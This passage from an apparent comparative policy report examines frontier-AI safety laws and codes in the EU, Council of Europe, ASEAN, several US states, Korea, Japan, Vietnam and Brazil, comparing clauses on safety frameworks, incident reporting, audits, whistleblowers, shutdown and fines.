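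The Code's provisions on publication are weaker than those in the Seoul commitments. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories give their frameworks and reports to the AI Office but have to publish only summaries, and only where this is needed to reduce risks. They can be exempt from publishing even a summary for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

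### Outside testing and the security of weights

Third-party evaluation addresses the problem of developers assessing their own models. Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluation but lets the provider do all of it. The Code requires independent outside evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal in a country with few specialists. The Seoul companies promised only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".

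The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it. This power and the developer's duty are in separate clauses, so a legislator could copy either without the other.

Rules on the security of model weights aim to prevent theft, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can often train away its refusals. The Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection", which leaves a lot of room for argument. The Code requires developers to specify which kinds of attacker their defences should stop, including outsiders and their own staff. The Seoul commitments cover unreleased weights. These clauses offer little protection once a developer has published the weights.

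### Reporting incidents

Incident reporting is how a regulator learns that a model has caused, or may have caused, serious harm. Of these clauses, it most resembles breach notification, and it raises the same question of how soon a report is due. The Act requires reports "without undue delay", while the Code sets four deadlines depending on the type of harm.

| Incident | First report due after the developer learns of it |
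|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A developer must report an incident even when it only reasonably suspects that its model was involved. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause.

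The two-day and five-day limits come from the Code. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes them as "specified in the EU AI Act", but Article 55 of the Act gives no number of days. The Act does set similar limits of two, ten and 15 days for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. A country that copied Article 55 alone would get a reporting duty with no deadline, much like the breach clause in Malaysia's data-protection Act before the regulator's guidelines added a 72-hour limit.

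A graded scale also requires the developer to classify an incident before it knows which deadline applies. A death in a hospital whose systems have failed could fall into the first row or the third. The safest course is to meet the shorter deadline and correct the report later.

The European Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This avoids the problem in Vietnam's data-protection law, where a company that reports a violation may be confessing to one. The law firm doubts whether the assurance will hold in practice, but a country that copied the reporting clause could remove that doubt by writing the assurance into its statute.

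### Whistleblowers and shutdown

Whistleblower protection stops an employer from punishing staff who report dangers or violations. It matters more for frontier AI than for most industries because so much of the evidence stays inside a few companies. The AI Act relies on the EU's general whistleblower directive, which protects people who report violations of the Act. Under the Code, developers should also tell their staff about the company's protection policy. A country without a general whistleblower law would have to write its own protection, since the AI Act contains little more than a cross-reference to the directive.

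A shutdown capability is the technical means to stop a model promptly, including every copy the developer controls. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required one. The EU texts and the Seoul commitments do not explicitly require one.

The nearest EU equivalent is withdrawal from the market. Under the Code, a developer should restrict or withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable, and the Commission can demand the same. But a withdrawn model can keep running on the developer's own servers, so withdrawal would be a poor substitute if the danger came from how the model behaved inside the company.

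### EU enforcement and the simplification package

The duties on frontier models took effect on 2 August 2025. The power to fine providers followed on 2 August 2026, the date the compliance website RiskTemplate (2026) had given companies in May. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. If a country changed "higher" to "lower", as Kenya did in its data-protection law, that company's maximum fine would fall to €15 million.

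The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office and can demand documents, test models and require a provider to reduce a risk. As of early December 2026, it had held the power to fine for only four months, so it was too early to tell how willingly it would use that power.

The AI Office is part of the Commission, the EU's executive, whereas the GDPR requires independent authorities. This arrangement may suit a body that needs scarce technical staff and has to deal with very large foreign companies. It also means that a government could copy the EU's frontier rules and put a ministry in charge without weakening the template.

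The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, as part of its effort to simplify digital rules. The regulation took effect on 27 July. It postponed the rules on high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide. It also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

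The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI left the frontier clauses largely untouched. *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), from the law firm CMS, describes the main obligations for general-purpose models as "generally unchanged". The AI Office gained some power. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the office now has exclusive oversight of AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. National authorities still oversee a few exceptions, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

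The EU has clearly weakened one duty elsewhere in the Act. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding. A country that copied the clause in early 2026 therefore has a stricter version than the EU does.

The European Union delayed the high-risk rules, saying that late technical standards and late national arrangements had placed a heavy burden on companies. Article 55 also depends on codes and standards outside the Act, so a country that copies it needs its own code or a clause that accepts the European one.

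### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius, has no frontier-AI clause. It does not mention general-purpose models, training computation, model weights or incident reports. The treaty addresses the effect of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law and, according to its explanatory report, does not aim to regulate AI technologies "as such".

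Some of its general duties could still apply to frontier models. States must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems, including documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before first use. They must also consider whether certain uses need a ban or moratorium. Article 26 requires independent oversight bodies with adequate powers and resources, which is more than the EU asks of its AI Office.

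The explanatory report goes a little further than the treaty. It mentions giving independent auditors access to AI systems. For systems that make or inform decisions affecting human rights, it also suggests that the system have constraints it cannot override and respond to a human operator, which is close to a shutdown capability. However, the report presents both ideas as options and is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

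The treaty is also easy to satisfy. A state may apply the treaty's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the principles and Ukraine to take other measures, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Under the explanatory report, states can comply through guidance and other non-binding measures. The treaty excludes national defence and lets states exempt national security, whereas Convention 108+ covers both with limited exceptions. The AI treaty also excludes most research on systems not yet available for use.

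As of 23 October 2026, the treaty had 21 signatories, including Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, but only the EU had ratified it. It takes effect at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. Even if four more signatories had ratified it the next day, it could not have taken effect before February 2027.

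Most middle powers outside Europe can't join the treaty yet. Eleven non-European states and observers, including Australia, Mexico and Argentina, helped negotiate it and can sign now. Others, such as Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea, can join only after it enters into force, and only if every party agrees to invite them.

The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so the Council could add frontier clauses in a protocol. It added supervisory authorities to Convention 108 this way in 2001, 20 years after the original convention.

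### ASEAN's guides

Neither of ASEAN's guides has a frontier-AI clause. The first, from February 2024, offers voluntary advice to organisations that use "traditional AI". Its seven principles include transparency, fairness, security and human-centricity, and it recommends that organisations assess risk and decide how closely people should supervise a system.

An expanded guide of 2025 covers generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. It recommends incident reporting, outside testing and better security, so it covers some of the same subjects as the EU's Code. But it applies to generative AI in general, without a compute threshold, and it sets no reporting deadline and provides no authority to receive the reports.

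A Southeast Asian law could therefore include everything in ASEAN's texts and still have no frontier clauses. Its drafters would have to take a compute threshold or a 15-day reporting limit from another source.

### The texts compared

| | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice | Council of Europe treaty | Seoul commitments | ASEAN guides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Not explicit | Required | None | Promised, with publication | None |
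| Risk assessment | Required | Required, with four named risks | AI in general | Promised | Advised for AI in general |
| Mitigation | Required | Required before going ahead | AI in general | Promised | Advised for AI in general |
| Security of weights | Required | Required, in more detail | None | Unreleased weights | General security advice |
| Incident reporting | Without undue delay | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | None | None | Advised for generative AI |
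| Third-party evaluation | Commission may order it | Required, with exceptions | Optional | As appropriate | Advised for generative AI |
| Whistleblower protection | Through an EU directive | Company policy | None | None | None |
| Shutdown capability | Market withdrawal only | Market withdrawal only | Not in the treaty text | None | None |
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | Uses the Act's | None | None | None |
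| Power to designate models | Commission | Uses the Act's | None | None | None |
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary; helps to prove compliance with the Act | Binding on parties once in force | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Enforcer | Commission, through the AI Office | Commission, under the Act | National oversight bodies | None | None |

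## What US states kept, weakened and dropped

California's legislature passed a strict frontier-AI safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. Three states have since enacted milder laws: California's SB 53 in September 2025, New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 (rewritten the following March) and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. The drafts are public, so researchers can tell which clauses legislators removed and which the drafts never contained, a distinction that data-protection researchers could rarely make.

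California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the only one in force in early December. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois does not require a safety framework or an audit until 2028.

The table compares the California Legislature's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) with the laws as they appear in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

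| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes, with a standard of reasonable care | Yes, no standard | Yes, no standard | Yes, no standard |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Required | No | No | No |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No; disclose any use of outside evaluators | No; disclose any use of outside evaluators | Every year from 2028 |
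| Incident report | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, including contractors' | Employees who handle risk | None | Employees who handle risk, plus a wider general law |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost; some fine-tuned models | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue needed for the full duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
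| Size of catastrophe | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as California | Same as California |

Of SB 1047's provisions, the safety framework and incident reporting appear in all three state laws, whistleblower protection in two, audits in one, and the shutdown capability and release ban in none. The three laws are not independent tests of which provisions survive, because New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53 word for word.

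### A safety framework without a standard

Under SB 1047, a developer had to write a safety protocol before training a model. The protocol's protections, if carried out, had to be enough to meet a legal duty of reasonable care against mass casualties and similar harms. Under the three enacted laws, large developers must instead describe how they approach ten topics, including dangerous capabilities, mitigation and the security of unreleased weights. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of a July 2025 draft, that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans".

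So the states kept the document but dropped the test of its quality. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, objects that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. That is a fair description of the American laws, but it is too strong as a claim about all laws, since the EU's AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks.

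The main defence of these laws is that they make a developer's own promises enforceable. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. However, the developer may change the framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company that expects to miss its own standard can lower it first. According to ARI, each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years.

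SB 1047 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislators removed a similar ban from an early version of RAISE, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier-AI rules by the think tank CSIS. In April 2026 Anthropic chose to give Mythos, a model that can find software vulnerabilities by itself, only to vetted organisations, and CSIS argues that no authority could have compelled that choice. Two months later the federal government used an export-control directive to block non-US citizens from using the model. The government evidently had some power over access, but not under a frontier-AI law.

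### Shutdown and audits

California dropped the shutdown requirement in two steps. SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down their models, including those still in training. The committee's July 2025 amendments to SB 53 only required developers to disclose whether they could do so, and the final law does not require that disclosure. CSIS finds no shutdown requirement in any of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan.

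The audit clause changed much more. The same committee's earlier analysis, *SB 1047*, records that in 2024 it proposed amending that bill to require audits from 2028, and the version that reached the governor moved the date up to 2026. The July 2025 amendments to SB 53 set the start date at 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. Two months later the bill no longer required audits. California's law requires large developers only to describe how they use outside evaluators and disclose the extent of their involvement. New York's legislators also removed a mandatory outside evaluation from RAISE after fierce opposition, and the bill ended up with California's wording.

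Illinois then enacted the audit requirement that California had abandoned. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The wording is close to SB 1047's. A developer must "annually retain" a third party to audit its compliance, and must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use plus five years. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

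Several concessions may have helped the clause survive. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of confidential information, made in response to concerns from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency, Anthropic and a group called Secure AI. Legislators also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits. In addition, some of the industry was no longer opposed. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published a month before the Illinois governor signed the bill, supported annual audits as part of a federal law.

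The Illinois audit is also less demanding than SB 1047's would have been. The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties to write, publish and follow a framework, so the auditor could find that a company had fully followed a weak framework. Under SB 1047, the auditor would also have examined compliance with the shutdown duty and the release ban.

### Fewer incidents, reported faster

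California's SB 1047 would have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. California's SB 53 relaxed the deadline to 15 days, but New York and Illinois returned to 72 hours. (CSIS lists 15 days for Illinois, but the deadline in the enacted text is 72 hours.) In all three states, developers must tell an appropriate authority about an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours.

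As with data breaches in Singapore, it matters when the reporting period starts. New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A slow developer might argue that it can choose the later of the two. Illinois kept only the second trigger, so a developer there can't make that argument.

The definition of an incident narrowed at the same time, which may matter more than the deadline. Under SB 1047, theft of a model's weights could count if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 covered any unauthorised access to the weights. The final version covers such access only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and New York and Illinois copied that condition. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft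 alone would not trigger a report under any of the three laws, whereas the EU's Code of Practice would give the developer five days to report it.

California's legislators made a similar trade in defining a catastrophe. They halved the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50, which brings more risks within the law. But the July draft had counted harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the final text counts only harm from a single incident. If a model carried out three cyberattacks that each caused $400 million in damage, the draft would have let them be counted together as one scheme and pass the $1 billion threshold, while the final text would
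treat them as three separate incidents that each fall below it.

There is little evidence yet of how reporting works in practice. California's first annual summary of incidents is not due until January 2027.

### Whistleblowers

SB 1047 would have protected employees of developers and of their contractors. SB 53's special protection covers only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on a training team who notices a danger may not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

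RAISE lost its whistleblower clause. CSIS describes such protections as cheap and effective, so cost probably doesn't explain why the clause was dropped. New York's general employment law still applies, because the Act leaves other legal duties in place.

Illinois copied California's narrow definition but went further than California by amending its general Whistleblower Act, which now bars employers from punishing any employee who reports a violation of the AI law in good faith. California already required the same anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee who used it, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal reporting among the Illinois law's distinctive features.

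### Scope and enforcement

Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned in the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he nevertheless signed a law that keeps the 10^26 FLOP threshold and reserves most duties for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, where the committee had proposed $100 million.

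New York made a similar change. RAISE originally used a training-cost threshold of $100 million and also covered some cheaper distilled models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones. The final version uses California's thresholds instead. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counts three models above 10^26 FLOP and about 15 others that exceed only the EU's threshold of 10^25. The true numbers are probably higher, since developers often don't publish how much computation they used.

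Smaller companies that train a model above the threshold still have some duties in all three states, such as reporting critical incidents. But the penalty clauses for failing to report cover only large developers, so smaller companies face no penalty under them. This is easy to miss because the exemption is in a different section.

Each state caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for later violations. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.005%, while the EU can fine it up to 3% of revenue.

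SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models with a role in future changes to the thresholds. Under SB 53, which has no such board, developers send reports to the state's emergency office, and another department can only recommend new thresholds. New York restored part of what California had dropped by creating an office inside its financial regulator that can write rules and demand further reports. Fees from developers fund that office and the work of the Illinois emergency agency. This should help both bodies avoid the funding shortages that have limited some data-protection authorities, though neither is independent of its state government.

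### How the bills came to look alike

The New York legislature passed RAISE in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing on changes with legislators. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amending law, signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the whole article and replaced it with one based largely on SB 53.

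Mistakes in the text show how closely the drafters copied other states' laws. New York keeps certain risk assessments confidential if companies submit them under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. In California's law, the section that corresponds to 1421 contains the duty, so New York's drafters probably moved it and forgot to update the cross-reference. Illinois seems to have taken its registration clause from New York, since both states penalise anyone who operates an unregistered "large frontier model", a term that neither law defines.

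CSIS offers a broader explanation, based on a comparison of nine frameworks up to June 2026. Six are state bills: the four already described, Michigan's H.B. 4668, and Massachusetts's S. 2630. The other three are the safety chapter of the EU's Code, the Seoul commitments, and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. CSIS finds four measures in all nine: a safety framework, its publication in some form, risk assessment, and risk mitigation.

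CSIS thinks the frameworks developed together because the same people and companies worked on them. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another group and co-wrote the California report that guided SB 53. The same few developers lobbied in each jurisdiction. CSIS doubts that the EU simply exported its rules, because the 10^26 threshold in the state bills comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

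This explains why similar clauses appear in so many drafts, but it explains less well which ones survive. Bengio argued for outside evaluation in Europe, where it stayed in the Code with exceptions. He also backed a Californian bill that required audits, but it did not become law. CSIS attributes such losses to industry opposition. It also suggests a "lock-in effect", in which Newsom's signing of SB 53 made it the benchmark and other states moved towards it.

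Lock-in fits New York well. It also fits Massachusetts, where the bill has much the same thresholds and leaves outside evaluation optional. It fits Illinois only partly, because Illinois included audits and a 72-hour deadline after California had dropped both. Michigan will be a better test. Its bill requires audits and covers developers that spend over $5 million on a model and over $100 million on models in a year, but lets them decide whether and how to report incidents. Neither Massachusetts nor Michigan had passed its bill when CSIS finished its comparison.

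The nine frameworks also provide fewer than nine independent cases. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills, New York rewrote its law to match the second, and Anthropic meant its proposal to influence legislators.

### The threat of federal pre-emption

State legislators have been working under the threat that Congress will pre-empt their laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed RAISE, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The order cannot repeal a state law, but a lawsuit brought under it might block one.

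A bipartisan draft bill of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. According to CSIS, the bill's frontier-AI rules have the same main elements as the state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the states' common requirements and then pre-empt state laws on the same risks, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". ARI would accept pre-emption only if the federal law sets mandatory safety standards that developers do not write themselves.

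The states have planned differently for federal rules. California and New York let developers meet state incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois would accept federal rules in place of its whole Act, but only if they also require independent audits. That condition keeps the audit clause in force if a weaker federal standard leaves state law in place, but Congress could still pre-empt the clause.

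### Limits of the American evidence

Most of the developers these laws cover are American, and several are headquartered in California. The state can easily inspect and sue them, but it would also lose jobs and tax revenue if they left. A government in Nairobi or Jakarta has much less leverage over the same companies and less reason to protect them, so it might find a strict clause easier to pass but harder to enforce.

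The same American lobbies also took part in one bill after another. For example, Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53, and a group of nearly the same name helped shape the Illinois audit clause. The lobbies' successes and failures may reflect American politics more than the clauses themselves. In other countries, local technology companies, security ministries and foreign trade partners could want different things.

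The states also had no regional template they were bound to follow. New York chose to copy California. A company that already publishes a safety framework for California can use the same document in New York, so it has little reason to oppose the clause again. The audit clause in Illinois is more informative, because no other state had required an audit.

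## What Korea, Japan, Vietnam and Brazil have enacted or proposed

Of these four countries, only South Korea has a law in force that sets safety duties for frontier models based on the computation used to train them. Japan and Vietnam have AI laws without such a clause. Brazil's Senate has passed a bill with a looser version of the clause, but the bill was still before the lower house in August 2026. Canada let its bill lapse, and Australia announced frontier duties in November 2026.

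As with data breaches, the dates determine which EU texts each country could have copied. The EU adopted its AI Act in mid-2024 but didn't have a Code of Practice until July 2025. The legislatures of Korea and Japan and Brazil's Senate finished their texts before then, so they cannot have dropped the Code's reporting deadlines or outside evaluators. The fair comparison for Korea and Brazil is with Article 55 of the Act, which places four duties on developers of frontier models. Vietnam's legislators could have used both the Act and the Code.

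### Korea's three conditions

Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires a company to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results of both to the science and ICT minister.

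The duty covers only systems that meet three conditions in the enforcement decree, which 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, sets out:

- Training took at least 10^26 FLOP in total.
- The system uses the most advanced AI technology.
- It could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

Some English summaries of the draft decree suggest a wider rule. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a rule covering systems above 10^26 FLOP "or otherwise designated" as frontier or high-risk. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives only the computation test. The ministry may have narrowed the rule before finalising it, but it said in December 2025 that it would keep the decree largely as drafted, so imprecise summaries are the more likely explanation.

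Korea's extra conditions give companies more to dispute. In the EU, a provider above the compute threshold has to rebut a presumption of systemic risk, whereas a company in Korea can concede that its model meets the threshold and still dispute whether the model is advanced or dangerous enough.

Korea's threshold is also ten times the EU's. The 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model in the earlier example would fall under the EU's rules, but its developer would have to use more than eight times as much computation before Korea's duty could apply.

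CSIS's May 2026 count of three models above 10^26 FLOP is a reasonable starting point for estimating how many models Article 32 covers. Some of those three might not meet Korea's other conditions, but developers have released new models since then, so the true number could easily be higher. Article 32 does not cover the 15 or so models that CSIS placed between the two thresholds.

Korea kept the duty to assess and mitigate risk found in Article 55 of the EU's Act but weakened the duty on incidents. A company must have a system for handling accidents, but Article 32 of Korea's law doesn't require it to report each one. The article also omits the EU's explicit requirements for adversarial testing and cybersecurity.

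Some of this could return without a parliamentary vote. Baker Botts explains that ministry notices specify what companies document, when they file it and how they manage incidents, while additional guidelines are non-binding. The ministry could therefore use a notice to tighten the reporting duty, much as Malaysia's regulator turned "as soon as practicable" into 72 hours.

A separate part of the Act covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems used in sensitive areas such as public services and school assessment. One system can fall under both sets of rules (Stimson Center, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). Operators of high-impact AI must plan for user protection and human oversight, but they need only "make efforts" to assess the effect on fundamental rights (Cooley). Kenya's data-protection law, by contrast, requires an assessment when the risk is high.

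### A very small fine

The largest fine under Korea's Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. If a company ignores Article 32, the ministry must first order it to stop or correct the violation, and can fine the company only if it disobeys the order.

The EU could fine a company with $20 billion in revenue about 30,000 times Korea's maximum for AI violations. Korea's data-protection commission fined SK Telecom 4,500 times that maximum in 2025, so Korean legislators have allowed large fines for data-protection violations but chose not to for AI.

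An order to suspend a service could still hurt a company that earns money from Korean customers. The ministry seems unlikely to use that power often, at least at first. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, describes the ministry's approach as "minimum regulation". During a grace period of at least a year, the ministry will generally defer investigations and fines, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human-rights violations.

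MSIT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* offered a grace period on fines when the public consultation opened in November 2025. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry later rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves. Thailand's cabinet, by contrast, postponed the duties in the country's data-protection law.

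Lobbying may explain some of this caution. In September 2025, ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* urged the Assembly to narrow the Act's definitions and fix its "blunt regulatory triggers". The ministry kept the computation threshold and conceded mainly on enforcement, which is easier because it needs no change to the statute and the government can withdraw the concession later.

### Korea's amendments

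The Assembly amended the Act on 30 December 2025, before it had taken effect. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes changes that promote AI in the public sector, support specialist staff and widen the definition of people who have difficulty using AI. The last of these changes took effect in July 2026.

Safety came up more often in the amendment bills of the following summer. Members introduced nine between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues proposed one that would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the law covers high-impact AI only in general terms and has no proper system for high-risk models.

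This would add the power to designate models, which Korea left out when it borrowed the idea of a threshold. Another bill would require companies to set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. Others would loosen the Act, for example by exempting simple photo edits from the duty to label AI-generated content. None of the nine bills had passed by early August.

*AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that in November the government's national AI strategy committee decided to prioritise amending the Basic Act and other existing statutes over writing new laws. Defence and national security, which the Act excludes, are to get separate legislation.

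### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan's parliament passed its AI law on 28 May 2025. The official translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), has 28 articles. Ten set up a strategic headquarters inside the government, and most of the rest concern research, education, a national plan and the responsibilities of public bodies.

The Act places few duties on developers. Article 7 encourages businesses to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and requires them to cooperate with government measures. The Act doesn't require developers to assess their models, write safety frameworks or report incidents.

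Japan's act has no penalties either. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* contrasts the act's basic principles with the detailed prohibitions in the EU's AI Act. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* explains that under Article 16 the government can issue guidance and advice to a company that doesn't meet its obligations, and can publish the company's name if necessary. Being named might matter more than a $20,000 fine to a company that sells to the Japanese government or to large Japanese firms.

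Japan's Act doesn't follow the EU's model, so it would be misleading to say that Japan dropped the EU's frontier clauses. The Act is closer to the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which Japan has signed and which also lets states rely on guidance. The Japanese government approved its own guidelines on the appropriate development and use of AI on 19 December 2025 and an AI Basic Plan four days later.

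The plan would strengthen Japan's AI Safety Institute so that it can carry out technical evaluations, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026). A well-staffed institute could learn a lot about frontier models from these evaluations. But the Act doesn't require developers to submit models for testing, so the institute depends on their voluntary cooperation.

Japan was much more willing to borrow from EU law on data protection, where it created an independent authority partly to obtain an EU adequacy decision. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent of that decision. A Japanese developer that sells in Europe has to follow the EU's AI rules regardless of Japanese law, so Japan would gain little market access by copying them.

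### Vietnam's tiers of risk

Vietnam borrowed more heavily from the EU but left out its clauses on frontier AI. The National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* finds that the law took many of its concepts from the EU's AI Act.

Vietnam's AI law sorts systems into high, medium and low risk, according to VietnamPlus' *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework*. Providers classify their own systems before release and must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology if the risk is medium or high. The law has no separate category for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and no compute threshold.

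This approach suits a hospital's diagnostic tool better than a frontier model. The risk from a general-purpose model depends on what people do with it, and its provider may not know that in advance. A provider that describes its product as a writing assistant could plausibly choose a low tier, even if the model can also find software vulnerabilities.

The bill originally had a fourth tier. VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings* describes an "unacceptable" category of systems that nobody could develop, distribute or use. The final law removed this tier but still has a list of prohibited acts. Banning certain acts leaves the system itself legal, so it offers less protection against a model that is dangerous whoever uses it.

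The incident clause survived in Vietnam's law. According to the government's own translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), developers and providers must fix, suspend or withdraw a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. This duty applies to AI in general, so frontier developers must report too. Like Article 55 of the EU's Act, the law sets no deadline in days.

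Vietnam's 2025 law on personal data also requires organisations that use AI to process personal data to classify the processing by risk and protect the data accordingly. The Ministry of Public Security oversees this law, while the Ministry of Science and Technology is responsible for the AI law, so one system may have to meet the requirements of both ministries.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI provisions of a third statute, the 2025 law on the digital technology industry, remain in force. Rajah & Tann Asia wrote that the AI law would replace them, but Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam's new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that they continue to apply alongside it. Smaller companies will probably struggle to tell which rules apply.

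### Brazil's unfinished bill

Brazil's Senate approved Bill 2338 on 10 December 2024. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reports that the bill had received almost 200 amendments and passed the committee after a deal between the parties.

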